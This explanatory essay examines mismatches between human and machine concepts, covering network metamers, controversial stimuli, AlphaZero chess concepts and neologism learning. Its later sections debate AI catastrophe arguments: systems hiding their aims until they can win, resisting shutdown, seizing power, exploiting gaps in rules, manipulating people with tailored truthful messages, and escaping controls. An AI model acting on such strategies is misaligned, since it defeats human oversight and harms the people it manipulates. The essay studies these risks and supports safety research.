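The game is much easier than the problem of the vault. The prompt states the secret, so the probe may only be finding a copy of it, and the experiment doesn't show whether the model uses that copy. Jayabahu could also train the second probe on the truth in conversations with rivals, because the experimenter had chosen the secret. The vault's owners could likewise stage thefts and label them, but only using tricks they had thought of.

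## How can people find a mismatch, or learn a concept only the machine has?

The cases that would reveal a mismatch may be ones that no person would think to try, so people who test a model only with their own examples can miss them. Researchers have therefore had computers search for such cases, so that people only need to judge the results. When a machine has a useful concept that people lack, people can't compare its classifications with their own. They then have to learn the concept, or at least find a way to refer to it.

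### Images that match only for the network

Two physically different lights can look exactly the same. A mixture of red and green light can match a pure yellow light, for example, because both affect the cones in the eye in the same way. Scientists call such stimuli *metamers*. They show which differences a visual system ignores, and which stimuli match varies between people. The dots on an Ishihara plate look different in colour to most viewers but can look the same to someone who is colour-blind.

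In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers for neural networks. They recorded the activity that a natural image, such as a photograph of a cat, produced in one layer of a network. Then they changed the pixels of a random noise image in small steps until it produced nearly the same activity in that layer. Each later layer works from the output of earlier ones, so the activity in later layers matched too, and the network gave both images the same label.

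If the network ignores only differences that don't matter to people, people should still recognise a cat in the new image, even if they can tell it apart from the photograph. In the experiment, people sorted the images into 16 categories. They easily recognised images made to match early layers, which looked much like the originals. Recognition fell for later layers and was close to guessing for the last layers of ten vision networks, where many of the images looked like noise. Results were similar for two networks trained to recognise spoken words, when people had to pick the right word from 793.

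These are partial matches, since the network's category "cat" agrees with ours on ordinary photographs but includes images that nobody would call a cat. The noise produces almost the same internal activity as the photograph. Having to choose a label, as vision networks usually do even for noise, would not cause that similarity.

Most of the mismatches were specific to one network. Other networks generally failed to recognise the late-layer metamers of a standard network, and they did best on the ones people could recognise. So these networks don't seem to share an alternative concept of a cat. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) notes that other models are therefore about as useful as people for evaluating metamers, which makes large searches easier.

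Feather and colleagues found that adversarial training made metamers easier for people to recognise, though still harder than natural images. This training teaches a network to label images correctly despite small changes designed to mislead it. Training on pictures with altered textures, to make networks rely more on shape, did not make metamers easier to recognise.

A network can also pass this test without having any concepts. If it copied its input, the only metamer for a photograph would be the photograph itself, which people would recognise. The test also finds only differences that matter to people but not to the network, so it misses those that matter only to the network.

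Feather and colleagues considered whether each person might have similar quirks, but they couldn't check, because making metamers for one person in this way would require detailed access to that person's brain activity. They argue that a recognition system doesn't need such quirks, since changes to training and design reduced them in networks. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show that people have none. *MAME* describes another way to explore metamers, using people's feedback about what they perceive.

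### Letting two models disagree

Suppose a network learns to tell pets from wild animals. Owners usually photograph their pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras. The network could do well on ordinary test pictures by detecting the type of camera. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) use this example in *Controversial stimuli* to explain why a more accurate network is not necessarily more like a person.

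Their solution is to look for inputs that two models confidently classify in different ways. People can't agree with both models, so every such *controversial stimulus* on which people have a clear opinion is evidence against at least one of them. Nobody needs to know the right answer while the computer is searching. To find an image that model A classifies as a 7 and model B as a 3, the computer starts with noise and adjusts the pixels to raise this score:

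score = the smallest of *P*<sub>A</sub>(7), 1 − *P*<sub>A</sub>(3), *P*<sub>B</sub>(3) and 1 − *P*<sub>B</sub>(7)

Here *P*<sub>A</sub>(7) is the probability, according to model A, that the image contains a 7. If A gives 0.95 to a 7 and 0.10 to a 3, while B gives 0.80 to a 3 and 0.05 to a 7, the four numbers are 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95. The score is 0.80, above the 0.75 that Golan and colleagues required.

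They applied the method to nine models that recognise handwritten digits, a task that several very different kinds of model perform almost perfectly. Thirty people judged 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary digits. When both models in a pair had learned only to sort images into categories, the controversial images were usually meaningless to people, which was evidence against both as models of human judgment. This happened even with a network that had also trained on many images without digits. The model whose judgments were closest to people's had learned what examples of each digit look like, and it chose the digit that best accounted for the image. No model fully predicted people's judgments.

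*Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (Golan, Siegelman and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to text. A word can't be changed by a tiny amount, as a pixel can, so the computer either searched a large collection of sentences or replaced words in existing ones. One hundred English speakers judged which of two eight-word sentences they were more likely to encounter. With random pairs from Reddit, nine language models predicted people's choices about equally well, including one that was only a table of how often one word follows another.

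Controversial sentence pairs clearly separated the models. GPT-2 gave "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him" a higher probability than "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand", while another model, ELECTRA, did the reverse. All ten people who saw the pair chose the sentence about rust. Among the artificial sentences, GPT-2 gave "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope" a higher probability than "You can reach his stories on an instant", but all ten people chose the second sentence.

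GPT-2 still matched people best overall. But for every model, the computer could alter a real sentence without lowering the probability the model gave it, and people usually preferred the original. An earlier study reported that GPT-2's internal activity could predict nearly all the explainable variation in people's brain responses to natural sentences. Golan and colleagues suggest that a model can do well on typical sentences by using different features that correlate with the ones people use.

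GPT-2 dates from 2019, so its mistakes are no guide to those of current models, but the same method can be used on newer models. A developer could search for requests that one model classifies as harmful and another as harmless, then ask people to judge them. This would not reveal mistakes that both models make. For instance, strong Go programs from several teams misjudged rings of stones, so comparing those programs might never have exposed the problem.

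### Looking for chess ideas that people don't have

All these tests use human judgment as the standard. But the best chess programs play better than any person, so when a program and people disagree, the people are more likely to be wrong. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found many human chess concepts in its network. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked instead for concepts in the machine-only part of Kim's diagram.

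They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activity. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations of the game. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation it preferred with a worse one from the same position. Let *z*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>+</sup> be the activity after *t* moves of the preferred continuation, and *z*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>−</sup> the activity after *t* moves of the worse one. They searched for a direction *v* that satisfies

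*v* · *z*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>+</sup> ≥ *v* · *z*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>−</sup> for every *t*

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two lists and adding the results, which measures how far the activity points in direction *v*. The direction may represent something the preferred plan increases, such as how active the pieces are. The inequality is reversed for something the plan avoids. Many directions can satisfy a few conditions by chance, so the researchers added worse continuations that branched off at different moves, and favoured directions that involved few units.

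This produces many candidates that are familiar or useless. To make new ideas more likely, Schut and colleagues used positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero from late in its training chose different moves. They then applied two filters.

- **Teachability.** They collected positions that illustrated a concept and found an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of them. They trained the earlier version on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.
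- **Novelty.** They built one set of directions from the network's activity on grandmasters' games and another from its activity on AlphaZero's own games. They kept a concept only if the AlphaZero set could reproduce it more accurately. This eliminated 27.1% of the remaining candidates, leaving fewer than 2% of the original number.

The novelty filter shows that a pattern fits AlphaZero's games better than people's, but people might already understand the idea and rarely use it. The teaching results are also hard to interpret. Earlier versions of AlphaZero that trained on a concept's positions improved more than versions that trained on random positions, even when tested on random positions. The selected positions may have been better chess lessons in general.

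### Teaching four grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. Each grandmaster first attempted four puzzles per concept, for three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions, without names or explanations for the concepts, and tried new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

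| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero instead moves the bishop further up the board, where Black can attack it with a pawn, and then retreats it to the square the grandmaster chose. The bishop ends up on the same square, but the pawn's advance has weakened the defence of Black's king. In one continuation, White then gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad exchange, and has the better position. Without the pawn's advance, White would be losing. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for the concept before studying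 it and two of four afterwards.

Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept because it had only four participants. They acknowledge that AlphaZero's solutions may have prompted the players to look for surprising moves in general, though they think this is less likely with players who do that routinely. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions would have helped settle the question. The researchers used such a comparison when teaching earlier versions of AlphaZero, but not when teaching people.

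It is also uncertain how alien these concepts are. Schut and colleagues concede that it may not be clear what the puzzles for this concept have in common. They suggest that AlphaZero differs from people partly in which ideas it applies to a position, since it puts less weight on the value of pieces and switches more readily between sides of the board. If so, AlphaZero may mostly apply familiar ideas where people usually wouldn't. The teachability filter makes this more likely because it discards any concept that a learner can't pick up from a small set of examples, and the discarded concepts may have included the strangest ones.

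### A new word for a frozen model

The grandmasters learned the concepts from examples and didn't need names for them. A name would be useful for asking a language model to apply or avoid a concept. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) created such names by training in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. A language model turns each token it receives into a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers added a new token to Google's small open model Gemma 3 4B and trained only that token's embedding, so the model behaves exactly as before when the token is absent.

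To teach a model a new word for one-sentence answers, researchers took 700 questions, added the request "Give me a [new word] answer" to each, and paired them with one-sentence replies. No example included an explanation of the word. Training adjusted the word's embedding to make these replies more probable than the model's usual ones.

Hewitt and colleagues then asked the model to describe the new word. For one word they had trained on incorrect answers, the model described such answers as having "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". The model may invent a description like this, so they tested it by putting it into the prompt in place of the word. If the model behaves the same way, the description captures at least part of what the word does.

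The table shows how well the new words, the descriptions and the best single-word synonyms worked. A score of 0% means the model behaved as usual, and 100% means it matched the training examples.

| What the training examples had in common | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
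| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long descriptions did well, but Gemma didn't produce them alone. The researchers asked Gemma a series of questions about each word, and a more powerful model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed the replies into an instruction. Gemini could have based the instruction on the style of Gemma's replies as well as on what they said about the word. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this happened with the word for frequent use of "like".

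A high score also doesn't show that a description means the same as the new word, because the two could match on the quality the researchers measured and differ on others. The description for wrong answers recommended random words, strings of characters and unfinished sentences. Such replies are wrong, and they scored higher than the training examples, but they would be useless to someone who wanted plausible mistakes for a quiz.

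### The word "lack"

In an early experiment, researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of a new word it had learned from one-sentence answers. One synonym it gave was "lack", which they took for a mistake. But when they added "Give me a lack answer" to questions, Gemma's average reply fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Its "lack" recipe for tiramisu listed a few ingredients and ended with "Repeat." Gemini 2.5 Flash had never been trained on the new word, but its median reply also fell, from 37 sentences to 4.

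Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a *machine-only synonym*, meaning a word that has the same effect on a model as another word, though to people the two seem unrelated. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about the work, adds that asking Gemma for a single-sentence answer did not produce the same terse tone as "lack". In that respect, "lack" described the training examples better than the phrase the researchers would have chosen.

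The example is striking, but people might also guess that a "lack answer" should leave things out. Asking some people to write one would be a simple check. Other synonyms may reveal more about the method than about the model's concepts. Training has to start from some embedding, and the new words for flattery, wrong answers and frequent use of "like" started from the embedding of "single". Gemma's synonyms for them included "unique", "tiny" and "solitary", which may describe the starting point as much as what training added. This wouldn't explain "lack", since the researchers say the new word it was a synonym for started from an embedding with little meaning.

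There are other reasons to be cautious about what models say about themselves. Claude 3.5 Haiku described the school method of addition after using a different one. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) tested 21 open models by comparing their answers to questions about sentences with the probabilities they gave those sentences. If a model had special access to its own knowledge, its answers should predict its own probabilities better than they predict those of a nearly identical model. The study found no such advantage. According to the blog post, nobody knows under what conditions models can describe what they have learned.

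Later work has changed both the questions put to the model and its training. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) includes a prompt for the model to be honest and introspective, and to give a description that would cause the behaviour if used as an instruction. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) also trains the model to name, recognise, compare and describe what the new word stands for. This training may help the model understand the word more fully, but it makes the model's descriptions weaker evidence of what it worked out for itself.

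Most of these words stand for things people already have names for, such as flattery. Hewitt and colleagues trained one that comes closer to a machine's concept. It describes answers to which a Gemini model assigns a higher probability than it does to a reference answer, which people can't reliably detect by reading. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when the prompt contained the new word, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. A person could use this word successfully without being able to tell which answers it applies to. The word is similar to "gloobish", which people could define as whatever makes a machine's light flash.

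### Familiar labels for unfamiliar features

Researchers also name what they find inside models, and tend to use words they already have. A common tool for finding these things is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent a model's activity as a combination of many *features*, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers often name a feature by reading the passages where it is most active, or have a language model do so.

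Suppose the passages that activate a feature most strongly all mention primes between 32 and 1,368. "Prime number" is the obvious label, but "not divisible by any prime up to 31" fits just as well, and few people would think of it. Once the feature has the simpler name, readers may assume someone has ruled out the alternatives. To test the label, researchers can use it to predict where the feature should be active, then check cases likely to prove it wrong, such as 1,369, which is 37 × 37 and fits only the second label. They should also check passages where the feature is only weakly active, because a label based on the strongest examples may not fit them. Even very accurate detectors can respond to something other than the intended concept, as failures of probes have shown.

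In their earlier paper on vocabulary, Hewitt and colleagues describe this as confirmation bias, since researchers want to find exciting, human-like concepts in networks. They suggest giving a machine's concept its own name, such as "sentiment<sub>M</sub>" for what the sentiment neuron detects. But a separate name doesn't show where the machine's concept differs from the human one, so researchers still have to look for the differences.

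Avoiding human concepts is difficult even for researchers who try. Schut and colleagues found their chess concepts without human labels, but they explained one by linking it to familiar ideas such as controlling space and recapturing pieces. They point out that any description in ordinary language will resemble existing concepts, because its words already have meanings.

### Do we need new words?

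One objection to inventing names for a machine's concepts is that existing words are enough. People often explain something new by combining familiar words, so researchers could describe such a concept in a sentence or a paragraph.

Hewitt and colleagues accept that existing words may be able to describe any concept, but think the descriptions could be too long to be practical. Without the word "house", we would have to describe a house every time we mentioned one, and we couldn't form words such as "houseboat" and "courthouse". This is a good argument for short names, but it doesn't support the stronger claim in their paper's title, that we can't understand AI using our existing vocabulary.

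Their later experiments give some support to both sides. Ordinary English descriptions averaged 83%, not far below the 92% for new words, while the best single English words reached only 39%. But English speakers already had nearly all the concepts, which gave long descriptions an advantage. A fairer test would use concepts like those from AlphaZero, for which nobody has a good description.

A new word also doesn't guarantee understanding, since a person can use Gemma's word for probable answers without learning what makes them probable. Nor is a new word always necessary, as the grandmasters improved without any. A name is most useful once people have seen enough examples, including near misses, to apply it without asking the machine.

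### Cases that nobody can generate or judge

A search can prove that a mismatch exists, but failing to find one doesn't rule it out. Each repair to KataGo worked only until someone trained a new opponent that beat it. The searches for metamers and controversial images were also limited by where they started and how they changed the input, so a different search might have found other mismatches.

People must also be able to judge what a search finds. Anyone can see that noise is not a cat, and a judgment about a chess position can be checked against how the game ends. Many judgments about harm have no similar check. If a model classifies an unfamiliar financial product as harmful and experts see nothing wrong with it, the model may have noticed a danger that the experts missed, or its concept of harm may be faulty. People couldn't tell which at first, and asking more people who share the experts'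 view would not help.

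## When would a mismatched concept make a powerful AI dangerous?

A mismatched concept does damage only when the model, or a person who trusts its answer, acts on it. Some researchers expect the damage to wipe out humanity once AI systems are far more capable than people. Others think such systems could be safe with concepts slightly different from ours, as long as the differences don't affect the cases where a mistake would be disastrous.

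### From mistranslation to catastrophe

The argument for catastrophe comes from Yudkowsky. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth reconstructs it in roughly these steps:

1. People will build AI systems that pursue goals and are so powerful that we will have no bargaining power over them.
2. Human concepts have no faithful translation into these systems' own terms, perhaps because the translation would be too long to fit in the system.
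3. Every way of steering the systems therefore misses its target. They can't follow our instructions as we mean them, share our values or accept correction as we intend it. A system that wanted to keep humans around would keep whatever its own concept of "human" covers, and might replace us with something that fits the concept and needs fewer resources.
4. As the systems become more powerful, their concepts become stranger.
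5. Humanity dies when one of them pushes hard enough on the world for its concepts and ours to come apart.

Wentworth adds that the systems would realise all this themselves, which would give them a reason to hide their aims until they could win.

Wentworth gives the second step a 10% to 20% chance of being basically right and expects almost certain disaster if it is, so this route to disaster also has a probability of about 10% to 20%. He admits that the second step is oversimplified. He thinks Yudkowsky really expects that a faithful translation exists but is very long, so developers would have to be extremely precise to get it into a system. That would make the third step difficult rather than impossible.

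The first two steps are also in tension, because a system that could outmanoeuvre humanity would need some concept of what people want. One reader of the essay pointed out that a system with no concept of "easy to understand" might be bad at persuading anyone to release it, because its arguments would be too complicated to follow.

Yudkowsky replied that his main disagreement with Wentworth probably lies elsewhere. He doubts that current training methods can reliably aim a system at any goal its builders choose, even if a short translation of that goal exists. Wentworth shares this doubt and hopes other methods will work. Yudkowsky would therefore still expect trouble even if models turned out to have human concepts.

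Another reader asked why the argument doesn't apply to people, since two people's concepts of "be helpful" also differ slightly. Would one be doomed if the other became powerful enough? Someone answered that human brains are far more like each other than like an AI system. The same reader then asked how much difference is too much, and nobody in the discussion had a way to measure it.

### A search finds the exceptions

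The fifth step depends on *optimisation*, which here means searching for the option that scores best on some measure. Suppose a system has a million options, and its concept of safety is wrong about only 100 of them, which are harmful but score higher than everything else it counts as safe. Choosing at random from all the options, the system would pick one of those 100 only 0.01% of the time, but if it searched for the highest-scoring option it counts as safe, it would pick one every time.

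Between these extremes, the system might examine a random sample of options and take the best one it finds:

| Options examined | Chance of choosing a harmful one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% |

Only the amount of searching changes from row to row. In every row, a developer who tested the system's concept on random options would find it 99.99% accurate.

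The result depends heavily on the assumption that the harmful options score highest. If scores were unrelated to harm, the best option would be harmful only once in 10,000 times, however long the system searched. But harmful options often do score higher. For example, a system told to make money might find 10,000 fraudulent options that would each earn more than any honest one. If it rules out the 9,900 that fit its concept of fraud, the other 100 are the most profitable options left.

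KataGo's weakness shows the same effect, except that the search came from training its opponent to find positions that KataGo misjudged.

### Does a safe AI need exactly human concepts?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made a version of the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect training to produce systems with a complicated mix of strange drives that happen to earn high rewards. They argue that the world that best satisfied those drives would be worthless to us, and that a superintelligent system could create it.

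In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith agrees that if a system optimised the whole future very hard for slightly wrong values, the result would be roughly worthless to people. But he argues that developers should aim instead for a system that follows instructions and rejects options for *rogue* behaviour, such as resisting shutdown or taking over the world.

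This is close to what researchers call a *corrigible* system. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* describes the aim as AI that reliably wants to cooperate with its programmers, even as it becomes smarter and even though its values aren't yet quite right.

Carlsmith also points out that perfect values would not prevent a takeover. Almost any long-term goal is easier to achieve with more power, so even a system with perfect values would have a reason to take control, although it would then use that control well. To prevent a takeover, developers need the system to refuse power, which is a different task from perfecting its idea of a good future.

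Carlsmith thinks the concepts behind that refusal have to work only on the dangerous inputs that the system actually meets, meaning situations in which it could successfully go rogue. In the notation used earlier for partial matches, *m*(*x*) may differ from *h*(*x*) on many other inputs, as long as the two agree on these dangerous ones. Even some errors on dangerous inputs would be tolerable, because a system can behave oddly without seizing power.

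He imagines one AI system with the human concept of honesty and another with "schmonesty", which leads to honest behaviour throughout training and testing but differs from honesty in some other cases. If the first system is safe partly because it refuses to lie, the second may be safe too, because schmonesty may also match honesty in the new cases that matter. People already rely on this kind of overlap when they trust each other. Bob and Sally might disagree about whether some bizarre hypothetical act is honest, but that alone is no reason to expect Bob to cheat in an unusual situation where we would trust Sally.

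Carlsmith thinks it matters whether a system uses a concept to classify options or tries to maximise it. Recognising cats in unfamiliar photographs is easier than producing the most cat-like image possible, and probably needs a less exact concept of a cat. An honest person rules out lies and then chooses among the remaining options on other grounds, rather than looking for the most honest action available.

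The noise images that Feather and colleagues made support the distinction. They also show that a network's good performance on photographs is weak evidence about what a search will find.

Carlsmith's strongest criticism is that Yudkowsky and Soares argue mainly that a system's concepts won't generalise perfectly, which falls well short of showing that those concepts will fail catastrophically on the inputs that matter. He knows of no good argument that a slight change in a corrigible system's concepts would usually make it seek power. But the lack of such an argument is weak evidence of safety. Carlsmith himself calls relying on superintelligent systems with alien motives "extremely scary", and he agrees that a system that could destroy the world must meet a far higher standard than an image classifier. Strange concepts also make a system's behaviour harder to predict, so developers would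 find it harder to establish that the system meets that standard.

### Rules with gaps

A filter doesn't avoid the problem of search if the system is also maximising something else. In the fraud example, the system maximised money rather than honesty, and that was enough to lead it to the gaps in its concept of fraud. Carlsmith calls this the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem and counts it among the biggest problems for his approach. If developers block the harmful routes they can think of, the system may reach its goal by a similar route that they missed.

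The system would be less dangerous if it searched less hard for the best option. Suppose that, after applying its filter, it chose at random among the 10,000 highest-scoring options that remained. These would include the 100 harmful ones, so it would choose a harmful option 1% of the time instead of every time. Removing dangerous options would also help, for example by denying the system access to bank accounts. Carlsmith relies on both the system's motives and limits on what it can do for protection.

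He also suggests that the system's goal could depend on the same concept as its limits. If it makes money only as part of following its instructions, a distorted concept of following instructions might also weaken its pursuit of money, making it less useful rather than more dangerous. That is possible, but the distortion could also leave "make money" intact and damage only "don't break the law".

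The strength of the rule matters as well as its boundaries. A system that cares too little about honesty will lie when the stakes are high enough, while one that cares too much may become so preoccupied with avoiding any small chance of saying something false that it is useless. A rule can also stop working when the system learns more. Carlsmith compares this to a concept of lying defined in terms of Newton's physics, which might no longer apply properly once the system thinks in terms of quantum mechanics.

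A reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that good behaviour in new situations is weak evidence about a system that plans towards a goal. A system that cared only about reward would behave well only until it could escape its controls. Carlsmith treats such deliberate deception as a separate problem, and his reply about concepts assumes that developers have solved it. He noted in 2025 that nobody had yet seen a system decide to deceive people because it wanted a world that they would find worthless.

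Max Harms, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares, allows much less room for error. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he argues that any preferences a system had about the world, even good ones, would become distorted as it repeatedly improved itself. He thinks the only safe design has no such preferences and defers entirely to its human operators. But such a system would still need concepts of deferring and of who its operators are, and those could be mismatched too.

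Yudkowsky has made a similar point about paperclips. A system that wanted as many paperclips as possible would drift towards borderline objects that it counted as paperclips and we didn't. If we told it to ask us about each object and count it only if we say yes, the same trouble would arise over what counts as "ask", "us" and "say yes". Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), answers that a concept has to survive only as much searching as a particular system will actually do, not unlimited searching.

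### When people haven't worked out what a concept covers

The same essay qualifies Carlsmith's earlier one. A slightly inhuman concept may be good enough to rule out killing everyone or lying about one's aims, because those are plainly wrong and easy to recognise. Manipulation is harder to rule out, because people agree that brainwashing is manipulation but disagree about emotional rhetoric, and a very capable system would constantly meet cases less familiar than either.

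Suppose a system counts a message as manipulative only if it contains a lie or a threat. This definition fits many everyday cases. But if the system could predict how a particular person would react to each of a thousand truthful, unthreatening messages, it could send the one most likely to get the answer that served its goal, and it would not count that message as manipulative. Many people would call this manipulation, though others might call it good communication. Advertisers do something similar with far less accurate predictions.

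The system often couldn't settle the matter by asking us. The situation might be too complicated for anyone to follow, or there might be no time to ask. The wording of the question could also influence our answer, and the system might be able to predict which wording would get a yes and which would get a no.

In such cases, people would themselves have to work out how to extend the concept. Philosophers do this by proposing a general account, comparing it with their judgments about particular cases, and revising either until they fit. A system would need to start with a concept close to ours and extend it much as we would. Two systems could agree about every familiar case of manipulation but extend the concept differently. One might ask whether a message is true, and the other whether the person receiving it would object on learning how the system chose it. Carlsmith calls an inhuman way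 of extending concepts "schmilosophy". He thinks it could be safe in many cases, but that we could tolerate less of it for a concept like manipulation.

He expects a superintelligent system to know how people would extend their concepts. Getting it to extend them that way itself is harder. Training would need reliable judgments of its reasoning, and ethical reasoning can't eventually be checked against events as a forecast can. A reader added that human judgments don't seem safe when a superhuman system is optimising for them. The problem is circular for the concept of manipulation, because the people who judge whether the system has the concept right may be people it has manipulated.

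Some new cases may have no settled human answer, so there is no human verdict for a model to get wrong. Carlsmith's example is whether it is morally acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. There may be no single correct way to extend our moral practices to this question, but we may still want whoever answers it to reason as we do, even if we can't say exactly how we reason.

He thinks less is at stake in some unsettled cases. For example, it may be unclear whether a self-copying pattern in a computer simulation is alive, but the features that make the case doubtful also give us less reason to care about the pattern. This seems right for life but is less reassuring for manipulation, where everyday cases could be doubtful.

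People also disagree about how to extend their concepts. The same reader saw only two options, both unattractive: impose one philosophical tradition on everybody, or have AI systems somehow reproduce all the traditions or a compromise between them. Carlsmith accepts that someone has to decide whose way of reasoning a system should follow, just as with whose values it should serve.

He suggests that developers first build systems that avoid obvious wrongdoing, then use their help to make later systems extend concepts as people do. This could work for decisions that can wait, such as how to govern the settlement of space. But developers would have to address manipulation from the start, because the first helpful systems might already be able to manipulate the people they were helping.

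### Should concepts come before values?

If mismatched concepts can spoil both instructions and values, it seems sensible to align the concepts first. Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024) argue for this in *Concept Alignment* with an example from child psychology. Young children who see equal amounts of liquid poured into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one believe that the tall glass contains more. A child and an adult who both want to share juice fairly might therefore disagree about whether they had done so. Kim similarly used the word *jeong* to show that aligning the values of people from two cultures can require explaining a concept first.

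*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) shows how ignoring someone's concepts can lead a machine to the wrong conclusion about what they want. In the paper's example, Alice would rather buy coffee at a bakery than at a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a closed courtyard, and the only way in is through an unlocked building. Alice doesn't realise that she can walk through it, so she goes to the restaurant. If the machine's model of Alice includes the route through the building, it will infer from her choice that she prefers fast food.

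The paper gives an upper limit on how much reward a machine could lose by making this assumption:

gap ≤ *γ* × *R* × *t* / (1 − *γ*)²

Here *R* is the size of the largest reward for a single step, and *t* measures how far the person's beliefs about what each action leads to are from the truth. A reward one step later is worth *γ* times as much as the same reward now. If *R* is 1 and *t* is 0.01, the limit is 0.9 when *γ* is 0.9, and 99 when *γ* is 0.99. A small mismatch can therefore cause a much larger loss when the task has a long horizon, although the formula gives the worst case rather than the usual one.

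The researchers tested the idea with simulated people in simple mazes, where light-coloured squares were shortcuts that some people overlooked. One program inferred only which goal the person preferred. When the person had overlooked the shortcuts and could reach their favourite goal in just one of three mazes, that program inferred the wrong goal with high confidence. A second program, which also inferred whether the person had noticed the shortcuts, identified the correct goal.

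A hundred human participants judged the same routes. In this difficult case 70% were correct, compared with at least 98% in the other three. Their judgments correlated more closely with the second program's (0.97) than with the first's (0.76), but these correlations are based on only four cases. The instructions had also told participants that people might overlook the shortcuts.

This is good evidence that a machine can misread someone's values by ignoring how they see a situation. It is weaker evidence for working out someone's concepts before their preferences, because the successful program inferred both together. The mismatch is also the reverse of the one in Yudkowsky's argument, since the machine's model of the maze is correct and the person's is incomplete. Alice could also have the ordinary concept of an unlocked building and simply not know that this one is unlocked. The researchers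 had built both ways of seeing the maze into the program, but nobody could list every concept that might matter in real life.

The 2024 paper proposes that AI systems should share concepts with people at least as well as people share them with each other. That is a sensible minimum for conversation, but it may be too low for a system that searches far more extensively than any person, because no such search has ever tested the small differences between Bob's concept of honesty and Sally's. Sharing a concept is also not enough by itself, since a system can apply the concept of harm exactly as people do and still have no goal of avoiding it.

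### Capability and use

Some steps from a mismatched concept to a catastrophe depend mainly on how capable the AI is, and others on what people do with it.

| Step | How capability affects it | How use affects it |
|---|---|---|
| The system's concept differs from ours somewhere | Uncertain: learning more could bring its concepts closer to ours or make them stranger | Little, unless developers retrain the system on errors that users find |
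| The system meets a case where they differ | More capable systems have more options, including unfamiliar ones | Strongly: it depends on the tasks, and on how many cases the system handles |
| The system chooses an option it misjudges | Better search finds more of the errors | Instructions to maximise something make this more likely than instructions to do well enough |
| The harm is catastrophic and nobody can stop it | A weak system can't overpower people | Access to money, weapons or infrastructure makes it more likely |

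Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligent system to constantly face situations radically unlike its training, simply because it is more intelligent and has more options. Carlsmith replies that capability and exposure to danger need not increase at the same time. Developers could make a system more capable while it has no chance to go rogue, test it thoroughly, and only then give it riskier work. They could also keep checking a random sample of its work and training it on the results, so that dangerous cases would look the same to the system as those in its training.

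This is a reasonable plan if developers can recognise which situations are dangerous and are willing to move slowly. A system much more capable than its developers might find dangerous options they had overlooked.

More use makes a failure more likely even when capability stays the same. If a system's concept of harm fails on one dangerous case in 100,000, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure rises from 0.1% over 100 such cases to 99% over 500,000. Whether that would be a disaster depends on how much damage a single failure can do.

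Carlsmith hopes that if a few copies of a system went rogue on strange inputs, developers could use the rest to deal with them. That could work if such inputs were rare and scattered. But all the copies share the same concept, so it would work much less well if a change in the world presented them all with the same unfamiliar case at once.

A mismatched concept can kill someone even when the system isn't powerful. In a 2024 paper, Rane and colleagues mention a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian, which they attribute to the car having no concept of people crossing the road away from a crosswalk. The error was fatal because of the car's speed, and it didn't require superintelligence or a search for gaps in a rule.
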